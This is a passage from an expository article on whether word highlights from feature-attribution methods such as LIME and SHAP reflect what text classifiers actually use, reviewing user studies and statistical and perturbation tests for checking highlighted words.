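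Zhou and colleagues consider a false highlight on an article more misleading than one on another useless word. The difference grows when a reader compares several reviews. Suppose the highlights in each review are three articles that the classifier used and three words that it ignored. If the ignored words are random, they change from one review to the next while the articles recur, so a patient reader can dismiss the rest. But if the ignored words are articles from the wrong half of the review, they recur as reliably as the articles the classifier used, so each new review seems to confirm that articles matter wherever they occur.

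That rule is false, but it works often enough that readers keep believing it. A reader who counts articles anywhere in the review will predict the classifier's label correctly about 75% of the time, as would a classifier that ignored their position. When the two halves of a review contain different articles, the explanation highlights both "the" and "a" as reasons for the same label. This is a clue that something is wrong, but it doesn't show which articles to ignore.

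The closest experiment on how people learn rules from partly false highlights used curves instead of text. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told 200 people that an AI was sorting curves into two classes. Curves in one class had a small peak somewhere and curves in the other had a small valley, among random ups and downs of similar size. A heat map marked the stretch that supposedly decided the class. For three of the four groups, the researchers moved the marked stretch sideways so that it partly covered a neighbouring piece of curve irrelevant to the class. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more and described the rule.

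| Share of the marked stretch that was correct | Average share of correct predictions | Participants who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%, so people learned almost nothing from highlights that were 70% correct. Even so, 40% of this group agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those who saw fully correct highlights. Among people whose highlights were 55% correct, 37% still agreed.

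It is less clear that the false part taught people a false rule. Of the 51 people who saw fully correct highlights, 31 also named a wrong rule, because the task was hard. Baer and colleagues had no group without highlights, so they can't tell whether the shifted highlights misled people or just didn't help.

Readers sometimes invent reasons for highlighted words that puzzle them. Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, interviewed eight people who had seen hotel reviews with words such as "Chicago" highlighted as signs of a fake. All eight were confused and tried to work out why the classifier had relied on these words. Sometimes they arrived at explanations that had no basis in the classifier's behaviour, and sometimes they ignored the highlights. The classifier did use these words, so the explanations were wrong only about why. If it had ignored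 them, any explanation of why it used them would have been wrong.

### Do people believe the colours?

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, came closest to measuring what readers believe about a single highlighted word. They showed 50 online workers 150 short review sentences each, with every word coloured in some shade of red. The workers thought that a model had judged the sentiment of the sentences. For one word per sentence, they were asked, "How important (1-7) do you think the word ... was to the model?"

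The shades were random and there was no model, so none of the words had influenced anything. The workers' 7,500 ratings nevertheless followed the colour much more closely than any other factor the researchers tested. One worker gave a highlighted "it" the maximum rating of 7. The worker explained that "it" means nothing outside the phrase "care of it", but that the spaces between the words had no colour, so the AI must have judged "it" by itself. Another worker gave a red full stop only a 3, unsure why it would be important "even though the AI coded it as red color".

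These ratings don't prove that the workers believed what they reported. A high rating may show only that a worker had read the instructions, since the workers knew that a redder word was supposed to have had more influence. One of them defended a 7 by pointing this out.

English readers in the study apparently did not rate words like "the" as less important for being function words. How common a word was, and its grammatical role in the sentence, had no significant effect on its importance rating. Ratings did rise with word length up to about eight letters, so a short word like "the" got a somewhat lower rating than a longer word in the same shade. Longer words probably got higher ratings because their coloured area was larger, since the effect vanished when Schuff and colleagues replaced the colours with bars in a later experiment.

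Grammatical role did matter in a repetition where 25 German speakers rated sentences for a fact-checking task, and word frequency mattered in an English repetition that used real scores from Integrated Gradients. Even if readers discount short or common words, this wouldn't make them better at spotting false highlights, because they would discount the three "a"s that the beer classifier used as much as the three "the"s that it ignored. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reports that the words next to a highlighted word also influence how people interpret it.

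How people act on a highlight is better evidence of what they believe than a rating. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) asked 173 online workers to edit hotel reviews to lower a classifier's confidence in its label, "genuine" or "fake". The workers could reword a review, for example by changing "My husband and I" to "We", but had to keep the guest's experience the same. In the practice rounds, most groups saw highlights, and everyone saw the classifier's confidence change as they edited.

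With LIME highlights for a BERT classifier, the workers made 57% of their first deletions and 67% of their first substitutions among the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words. If they had ignored the highlights, that fifth would have received about 20% of the edits. They evidently expected that changing a highlighted word would change the result.

Contrary to this expectation, LIME's highlights did not help. Workers who saw them lowered the classifier's confidence by an average of 10.2 percentage points, compared with 10.7 for those who saw no highlights and 16.5 for those who saw highlights from Integrated Gradients. Edits to the words LIME highlighted still had more effect than edits to other words. Over all edits, the highlighted fifth of the words received 39% of the deletions and 49% of the substitutions. Workers relied on the highlights less as they went on, perhaps because a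 live display showed them which changes worked. Most people who read a highlight have no such display.

### When an odd word puts the reader on guard

An absurd highlight may do less damage than a sensible one, because readers may realize from it that the explanation is poor. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) describes both possibilities for explanations of wrong answers. At best, a bad explanation helps people notice the error, and at worst, a credible one leads them to accept the answer.

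The evidence is mixed on whether faulty explanations make people trust a model less. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations that didn't match the model lowered people's trust in a classifier of middling accuracy, while accurate explanations did not lower it significantly. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), people estimated ages from photos with a model's help, and some saw random heat maps. One participant said the model seemed to be "picking inaccurate locations", but faulty heat maps did not significantly reduce trust. Many participants judged the model by whether its estimates looked right.

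Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who expect a model to rely on content words may trust it less when the highlight is full of punctuation and stopwords. The loss of trust is deserved if the classifier did rely on them, as the newsgroup classifier relied on "Posting". But if it ignored them, readers trust a good classifier less because the explanation is wrong.

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) reports the most realistic test, in which three professional fraud analysts reviewed real online purchases. They approved, declined or referred to a senior analyst 500 transactions in each of seven conditions. In five conditions, they saw the transaction, a model's risk score and a list of six features that supposedly explained the score. Three of the lists came from real attribution methods, one contained random features,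 and one contained features chosen to be irrelevant, such as the seconds in the time of purchase or the last two digits of an IP address. The time in the table includes an allowance for the senior analyst's work on referred transactions.

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost through wrong decisions | Seconds per transaction | Passed to a senior analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction only | 9.5% | 79 | 5.9% |
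| Transaction and score | 8.9% | 51 | 2.2% |
| With TreeSHAP (a form of SHAP) | 9.7% | 67 | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 58 | 2.6% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56 | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 | 1.6% |

The false explanations led to about the same losses as the real ones, and none of the real ones improved on the score alone. Analysts were sure of 24% of their decisions with only the score, and of 27% to 36% with a real explanation. When the explanation showed random or irrelevant features, they were about as confident as they were without any explanation. They also rated the available information much worse than when they had no explanation, although the data and the score were the same.

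The analysts partly noticed, but they did not become more cautious, since they passed on fewer transactions than before. Amarasinghe and colleagues conclude that the analysts couldn't turn their doubts into better results. The analysts may instead have disregarded the lists and decided as they would have with the score alone. The random and irrelevant lists came last, and the researchers suspect that the analysts had learned by then to ignore explanations. With only three analysts and a fixed order, we can't tell from the experiment whether this happened. The random lists may also have included some features that the model used.

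A much larger study had a similar result. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, asked 796 online workers to choose the more accurate of two models for predicting Airbnb prices. Both models predicted prices in New York, but one was less accurate because it had been trained on listings in Los Angeles. The workers saw bars showing the importance of features such as the number of bedrooms. One group saw random bars, which the researchers call a placebo explanation.

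| Source of the bars | 19 features | 27 features | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

The table shows how often the workers chose the better model. Ridge and lasso are simple models that add up weighted features, so their bars showed exactly what the models did, yet the workers who saw these bars did no better overall than the placebo group. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people without useful bars chose the model with the smaller displayed error, although the instructions warned against this. That strategy would have been right in five of the ten comparisons with 19 features and six of the ten with 27, almost exactly the rates in the first row. If they did this, the random bars had little influence on their choices. The placebo group's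 result therefore doesn't show that its members believed the bars.

Readers with less at stake than a fraud analyst may be easier to satisfy. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites older research by Langer and colleagues, who found that people accept less informative excuses for small inconveniences. People notice a missing explanation, but an empty one may satisfy them unless something prompts them to examine it.

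### What the mistake can cost

Suppose a travel site uses a classifier to block fake hotel reviews, and an explanation highlights "my" and "family" in a blocked review. The site's staff worry that the classifier penalises people who travel with children, so they switch it off. If the classifier ignored both words, this was a false alarm, and the site now publishes fake reviews that the classifier would have caught.

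*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this kind of error is possible with some of the most popular methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. The result covers every method that is complete, meaning that its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a reference value, and linear, meaning that its scores for a sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each model. For reasonably flexible models, including neural networks, such a method can do no better than random guessing at detecting whether a model relies on a spurious feature. The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens in practice.

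The staff might instead try to repair the classifier by deleting "my" from all the training reviews. The next highlights won't contain "my", because the classifier no longer receives the word, so the repair will look like a success even if there was nothing to fix. It may also harm the classifier, because a word that made no difference in one review can be useful in others, as "um" was in the meeting transcripts.

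A false highlight is bad advice for someone who wants to change a decision. Suppose a bank rejects a loan application and names the applicant's number of credit cards as a main reason. The applicant closes two cards and applies again months later. If the model never used the number of cards, the second application will fail for the same reasons as the first. The workers who edited the words LIME had highlighted faced a milder version of this problem, and they did no better than workers who got no advice.

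Bilodeau and colleagues show that complete and linear methods can also fail to beat guessing at this task. This is partly because even a feature that contributed to the output can be the wrong one to change. Suppose a model adds 5 points to an applicant's score for every $1,000 of savings, up to $5,000, and nothing beyond that. An applicant with $8,000 gets 15 points more than a reference applicant with $2,000, so savings will rank high in the explanation, even though saving another $1,000 would add no points.

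Researchers who use highlights to form hypotheses risk pursuing a wrong one. Qu and colleagues gave four language models 30 words that a simple classifier had found typical of genuine or fake reviews of Chicago hotels, and asked what might explain them. The models suggested, among other things, that fake reviews tend to mention prominent place and brand names. This idea seems to have been worth pursuing, because city names were also among the strongest signs of a fake in reviews from Houston, New York and Los Angeles.

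A language model could have produced an equally fluent theory for a word that the classifier ignored. If "the" had been on the list, the model might have suggested that people who invent a hotel stay write about "the room" because they have no room of their own to remember. To guard against this, Qu and colleagues read the words directly from the classifier's weights and kept only those that were predictive in all ten rounds of training. They then gave the theories back to the language models, whose accuracy at spotting fakes rose by 2 to 5 percentage points. But that test used all the theories together, so a false one could have gone unnoticed.

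## How can one check whether a highlighted word mattered?

A neural network has no list of word weights like the one Qu and colleagues used, so a developer who doubts a highlight has to test it. The simplest tests run the classifier once more, and the most demanding ones train a new classifier.

### Deleting the word

The obvious test is to delete the highlighted word, run the classifier again and compare the two scores. A changed score shows that the classifier responded to the deletion, but a word can matter even if the score stays the same. For example, the earlier spam filter reacts to either "prize" or "winner". If it flags a message only because both words are there, deleting just one of them changes nothing. Zhou and colleagues point out that a popular way of grading explanations has this flaw. It deletes words one after another, so the first of these two words to be deleted appears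 useless.

So one has to delete groups of words too, but there are too many to try them all. A review of 145 words has 10,440 pairs and almost 500,000 groups of three. In practice, one would test only selected groups, such as all copies of the same word or all words with a similar meaning. For the beer review, that means deleting the three "the"s together. If the score doesn't change, the classifier didn't need them while the rest of the review was there. To support the stronger claim that they make no difference whichever other words remain, one would repeat the deletion in many copies of the review with other words missing. Testing a sample of these copies can make the claim likely but can't prove it.

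One can also replace the word, but the replacement has to be neutral. *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* (2025) masks the words that a language model named as important, asks the model to fill the gaps so that the sentiment flips, and counts how often the model's classification changes. A word can pass this test too easily, because the model may fill the gap with a short phrase. For example, the model could replace "the" in "the film works" to produce "hardly anything in the film works", which would change the label even if "the" had no influence on it. Replacing "the" with "a" is a fairer test.

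### Texts that nobody would write

Deleting words produces texts unlike those the classifier learned from. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object that the output on such texts depends partly on accidents, such as the random numbers the network started from, while readers expect a score to reflect what the model learned from its data. For a single trained model, they are unconvinced by the common objection that a drop in confidence could come from the strangeness of the text instead of the missing word, since the deletion caused the drop either way.

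One example is a BERT model that learned to rate the sentiment of single words. To score a word, the test replaces it with BERT's mask token, which never appeared in this training, and measures how much the rating drops. Suppose the model always rates "the" a neutral 0.5, but rates the mask 0.3 when trained from one random start and 0.7 when trained from another. "The" then scores +0.2 in the first model and −0.2 in the second, although both models learned the same thing about it.

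To help classifiers handle texts with missing tokens, Hase and colleagues also train them on such texts. For every training text, they add a copy with the same label that keeps a random 5% to 50% of the tokens. This lowered accuracy on normal texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets and raised accuracy on texts with missing tokens by up to 22.9 points.

The extra training also changed how important the highlighted words appeared. On all five datasets in the main comparison, removing the words LIME had picked lowered the model's confidence less than it had before the training. For yes-or-no questions about a passage, the drop shrank from 52 points to 36. Part of the original drop was therefore probably a reaction to odd text. But the retrained networks are different models, and training on fragments may have led them to rely on more words at once, so that each word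 matters less. Because retraining changes the model, it also can't explain a classifier that is already in use.

Without the extra training, accuracy depends heavily on how the words are removed. Hase and colleagues compared five methods and found that accuracy held up best when they used the mask token or hid the removed tokens from the attention layers. Accuracy was up to 10 points lower when they replaced the embeddings with zeros. After the extra training, the four methods they retested performed nearly equally.

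### The dispute over natural replacements

Another idea is to keep the text natural by having a language model suggest replacements. A method called input marginalization does this with BERT. It averages the classifier's output over BERT's suggestions, weighted by their probability, and subtracts this average from the original output. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, found a serious flaw in it. In the phrase "a good stepping stone", BERT suggests "stepping" with a probability of 0.979, so the average consists almost entirely of the original text. If $p$ is the probability of the original word, the difference in output is

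$$(1-p)\,\big(\text{original output}-\text{average output with other words}\big)$$

Even if every other word lowered the output from 1 to 0, "stepping" would get a score of only 0.021. Pham and colleagues randomised the classifier's weights three times, and the score of "stepping" stayed near zero.

This flaw matters for function words, because they are often easy to predict. In "one of the best", hardly any other word fits in place of "the", so the method would give it almost no credit even if the classifier relied on it.

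An earlier study had found that natural replacements work better than replacing a word with zeros or with a token for unknown words. Pham and colleagues reproduced this result, but when they added plain deletion to the comparison, the winner depended on the grading. The grading removes the top-scoring words and measures how far the classifier's confidence falls, so lower numbers are better. On film reviews, each method won when the grading removed words in the same way as the method did:

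| How the grading removes words | Scores from deletion | Scores from natural replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.424 | 0.473 |
| Natural replacement | 0.507 | 0.492 |

On four other measures, Pham and colleagues found no evidence that natural replacement works better than deleting one word at a time. One reason is that a single missing word barely lowers a classifier's accuracy, so replacing it can make little difference. LIME deletes about half of the words in each copy of the text, and filling those gaps with BERT's suggestions did improve its results on a test that removed the top-scoring words and retrained the classifier. But Zhou and colleagues note that a retrained classifier can reach the same accuracy using other words, in which case the test would reject a correct highlight.

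Hase and colleagues found, by contrast, that for texts with many gaps, averaging over natural replacements was regularly more than 10 points less accurate than the best alternative. This may be because the replacements add evidence of their own, for example when BERT replaces "good" with "bad". Plain deletion or a neutral swap therefore seems good enough for checking one highlighted word.

### How much does a useless word score?

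LIME gives small weights to unused words by chance. To find out how large these weights can get, one can insert words that have no effect and look at their scores. Vitale and colleagues inserted irrelevant sentences at random positions in coding prompts, matching the length of the other parts to within three tokens. They graded only the inserted sentences, because nobody could be certain that an original part had no effect.

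The inserted words can also provide a cut-off. Suppose we insert ten words into a beer review, confirm that the classifier's output stays the same, and run LIME. Ignoring signs, the weights of the inserted words range from 0.001 to 0.021, so we keep only the original words above 0.021:

| Original word | Size of weight | Keep? |
|---|---|---|
| stale | 0.310 | yes |
| bitter | 0.120 | yes |
| foam | 0.024 | yes |
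| the | 0.018 | no |
| of | 0.009 | no |

A highlight of the top four words would have included "the".

"Foam" only just passed. Sinha, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *When Features Beat Noise*, who use inserted random features to choose columns in data tables, derive how often a useless feature passes. If its score behaves like those of the $l$ inserted features, each of the $l+1$ scores is equally likely to be the highest. The chance that the useless feature beats all the others is therefore

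$$\frac{1}{l+1}=\frac{1}{11}\approx 9\%$$

for ten inserted words. In a review with 100 unused words, about nine would pass. Inserting more words makes the cut-off stricter, but it then also excludes more words that the classifier uses weakly.

Running LIME repeatedly works better. In 20 runs with new random copies each time, an unused word outranks all ten inserted words 1.8 times on average. The chance that it does so eight or more times is about 0.02%, so even among 100 unused words we would expect practically none to reach eight. A word like "stale" would outrank the inserted words in every run. *Powershap* (2022) also repeats the comparison, but with a single random feature and a newly trained model in each round.

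All of this assumes that the inserted words get the same kind of score as the ignored words already in the text. With LIME, one can make sure of this by adding ten imaginary words, which LIME records as kept or deleted in each copy but which never appear in the text, so the classifier can't respond to them. However, the cut-off only filters out weights that arise by chance. In the toy review from earlier, "good" had a weight of 0.3 although deleting it changed nothing. It would easily pass the cut-off because that weight reflects how the model behaves on the altered copies.

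### Statistical tests

Methods that rely on random samples can rank words differently each time. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, test whether the top feature would stay on top with unlimited samples. They estimate a standard error $\sigma$ for each score $\phi$. If the runner-up is the most serious rival, the test at the 5% level requires

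$$\frac{\phi_1-\phi_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}>1.96$$

Suppose both scores have a standard error of 0.01. For scores of 0.10 and 0.07, the difference divided by its standard error is 2.1, which passes. For 0.10 and 0.08, it is 1.4, which fails. On a dataset of loan applicants with 20 features, SHAP's top feature failed for more than a quarter of the inputs tested. Passing shows only that the ranking is stable, not that the word mattered, since more samples would also confirm the score of 0.3 for "good".

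Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2019), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, test the effect of the words themselves. They want to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of highlighted words that are false, or one minus the expected precision. Their more rigorous test replaces a word $K$ times with plausible alternatives and computes

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of replacements that score at least as high as the original}}{K+1}$$

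If two of 99 replacements score as high as the original word, $p$ is 0.03. Highlighting every word with a $p$ below 0.05 would produce about five false marks in a review with 100 ignored words. Burns and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which requires smaller values of $p$ when there are many words. At a false discovery rate of 15%, a single word out of 100 can be highlighted only if its $p$ is at most 0.15/100, or 0.0015. Reaching a $p$ that small takes at least 666 replacements for each word, or 66,600 runs of the classifier for one review.

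Their faster test needs only one replacement per word. It records the drop $z$ in the classifier's score when the replacement goes in. For an ignored word, a rise is as likely as a drop, so the number of large rises indicates how many of the large drops are due to chance. The test picks the lowest threshold $t$ for which

$$\frac{1+\text{number of words with } z\le -t}{\text{number of words with } z\ge t}\le\alpha$$

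where $\alpha$ is the permitted false discovery rate. If 40 words lower the score by at least 0.2 and three raise it by that much, the estimate is 4/40, or 10%. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Model-Agnostic Importance Measures* (2026) estimates false discoveries from the same kind of comparison.

Burns and colleagues applied a version of the fast test that catches changes in both directions to a BERT classifier and 1,000 film reviews. With the permitted share of false highlights set at 15%, the test highlighted about 4% of 95,518 words, or roughly four per review. Most of the highlighted words in their examples are like "terrible" and "disappointed", but "You" and "though" also appear. We can't tell from the test whether these two are errors, because it limits the share of errors without identifying them.

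The 15% is also not guaranteed here, because the proof requires the words to be independent. Burns and colleagues prove a separate bound for several words from the same review, but it is above 100% for reviews of this length. Simulations with known answers provide better evidence. In these, they permitted a rate of 20%, and the highest they observed was 21.2%. In one simulation, where features mattered only in pairs and were correlated with each other, the tests found at most 2.5% of the important features.

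The test's result also depends on the replacements. In a picture of an airship, a poor replacement for a patch of empty sky lowered the classifier's confidence from 0.97 to 0.81, so the test marked the sky as important. The user can at least look at the replacement and see what went wrong. In text, BERT will often replace "the" with "the", so this test, like input marginalization, is likely to miss function words that the classifier uses.

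Checking is harder with language models because their answers can vary even when the prompt doesn't. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) collects several answers with and without a change to a token and measures how far apart the two groups are. It then shuffles the answers between the groups 500 times. If few shuffles produce a distance as large as the original one, the change to the token probably affected the answers.

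### A trial run on a known model

All these tests check individual highlights. To find out whether a method can be trusted, Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run", in which one trains a model that must use a certain feature and sees whether the method finds it. They did this with their altered beer reviews and also with pictures of birds. They trained 100 networks to tell two similar species apart, with random labels and an artefact, such as a watermark or a blur, in every picture labelled positive. Seventy of the networks were more than 95% accurate, which was possible only by relying on the artefact.

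None of the five methods tested, including LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM, consistently gave nearly all the credit to the area of the artefact. SHAP did best, but where the artefact covered 40% of the picture, it gave that area 69% of the credit on average. The rest went to parts of the picture that could not help predict the label. The methods were often better at finding a watermark than at marking the place where one was missing, although a network can use its absence as evidence for the other label. SHAP also found faint watermarks, which developers most need help finding, less reliably than obvious ones.

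Failing a trial run is a good reason to drop a method, but passing is weaker evidence in its favor, because a method that works on an LSTM can fail on BERT, as Bastings and colleagues found. The trial should use the same type of network as the classifier being explained, with texts of similar length and a similar kind of clue. It should also include decoys like the non-correlating articles, because without them a method that marks every article would pass.

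### Pruning a rationale

Zhou and colleagues suggest pruning rationales after the model has selected them, but they don't develop a procedure. The simplest procedure is to remove any word whose removal leaves the classifier's output unchanged, but the result depends on whether each word is put back before the next is tested. Suppose that, of the six highlighted articles in the beer review, the classifier ignores the three "the"s and needs at least one "a". If we put each word back after testing it, all six look unnecessary, because at least two "a"s always remain. Removing all six would then leave an empty rationale, without the "a" the classifier needs.

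If we instead remove each unnecessary word before testing the next, only one of the three "a"s remains, and all three "the"s are gone. Precision rises from 3/6 to 1/1, but recall falls from 3/3 to 1/3. Which "a" remains depends on the order of the tests. The pruned rationale is therefore enough for the prediction and contains no unnecessary words, but it may omit words that the classifier used.

The selector must not run again during pruning, or it may choose different words. One should compare each new score with the original score rather than the previous one, because ten removals that each shift the score by 0.01 can add up to a shift of 0.1.

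### Removing credit from suppressor variables

A suppressor variable passes most of the tests so far, because the model really uses it, even though it is unrelated to the label. Gjølbye and colleagues designed PatternLocal for people who don't want to see such features highlighted. It starts with the weights $w$ of a simple local model, such as LIME's. It then takes real examples from the training data that resemble the input, and computes the simple model's output $\tilde y$ for each. The new score of feature $i$ measures how closely the feature varies with that output:

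$$a_i=\frac{\text{Cov}(x_i,\tilde y)}{\text{Var}(\tilde y)+\lambda}$$

The closest examples count most, and $\lambda$ keeps the result stable when there are few of them.

In one example, the label depends on whether two signals, $s_1$ and $s_2$, have the same sign. The model receives $x_1=s_1+d$, $x_2=s_2-d$ and $x_3=d$, where $d$ is noise. It needs $x_3$ to remove the noise, which it can do by computing $(x_1-x_3)(x_2+x_3)$. When $s_1=2$ and $s_2=1$, the local weights of the three inputs are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 1, so $x_3$ appears as important as $x_1$. PatternLocal changes the ratio to 1 : 2 : 0, provided the features vary together among nearby examples as they do in the whole dataset.

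Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on XAI-TRIS, a collection of small images in which the class depends on block shapes hidden in noise. In some versions they smoothed the noise, which turns background pixels into suppressors. PatternLocal's heat maps matched the shapes much better than those of other explanation methods, including LIME and Integrated Gradients. But when the shapes could move and rotate in smoothed noise, two simple edge filters with no access to the classifier did as well or better. They could do so because the benchmark scores a heat map by how well it matches the shape's location, not by whether it shows the pixels the classifier used. The researchers also tuned each method's settings using the correct answers, which aren't available for an ordinary classifier.

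For someone who wants to know what the model used, PatternLocal has the same drawback as Pattern: it gives no weight to $x_3$, which the model needs. It can also give a nonzero score to a word the model ignores. In the earlier example, the classifier looks only for "Francisco", and "San" always appears with it in the collection. LIME deletes the two words separately, so it can correctly give "Francisco" a weight of 1 and "San" a weight of 0. But in the real texts, "San" varies with the output exactly as "Francisco" does, so PatternLocal gives both the same score.

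The method would be hard to use on text anyway, because it needs many similar training examples whose features line up, as they do in brain scans taken from the same angle. The fifth word of one review doesn't correspond to the fifth word of another, and even if each feature is the presence of a particular word, two reviews may share few words.

### Changing the words that are not highlighted

A stricter cut-off removes false marks, but it can also remove words that the model uses. One can look for such omissions by changing the features that the explanation rates as unimportant. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb did this in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) for models that predict house prices from eight features and wine quality from eleven. They shifted each low-scoring feature by a fixed amount and checked whether the prediction or the explanation changed by more than a set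 tolerance.

| Method | House prices | Wine quality |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 33% | 28% |
| LIME | 30% | 26% |

The table shows the share of supposedly irrelevant features that had such an effect. This share was 100% with random scores, so the explanations did contain information. In a related test on the wine data, the lowest-scoring feature moved the prediction at least as much as the highest-scoring one in 26% of cases for SHAP and 20% for LIME.

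Spieker and colleagues caution that these results don't prove the explanations wrong. With so few features, all of them may matter, and some feature has to come last in any ranking. A low-scoring feature may also matter only in combination with others. The percentages include cases where only the explanation changed.

One can keep the highlighted words in a text and change the others, first one at a time and then in groups. If the classifier's score changes, the classifier uses something that wasn't highlighted, even if testing each highlighted word showed that it mattered.
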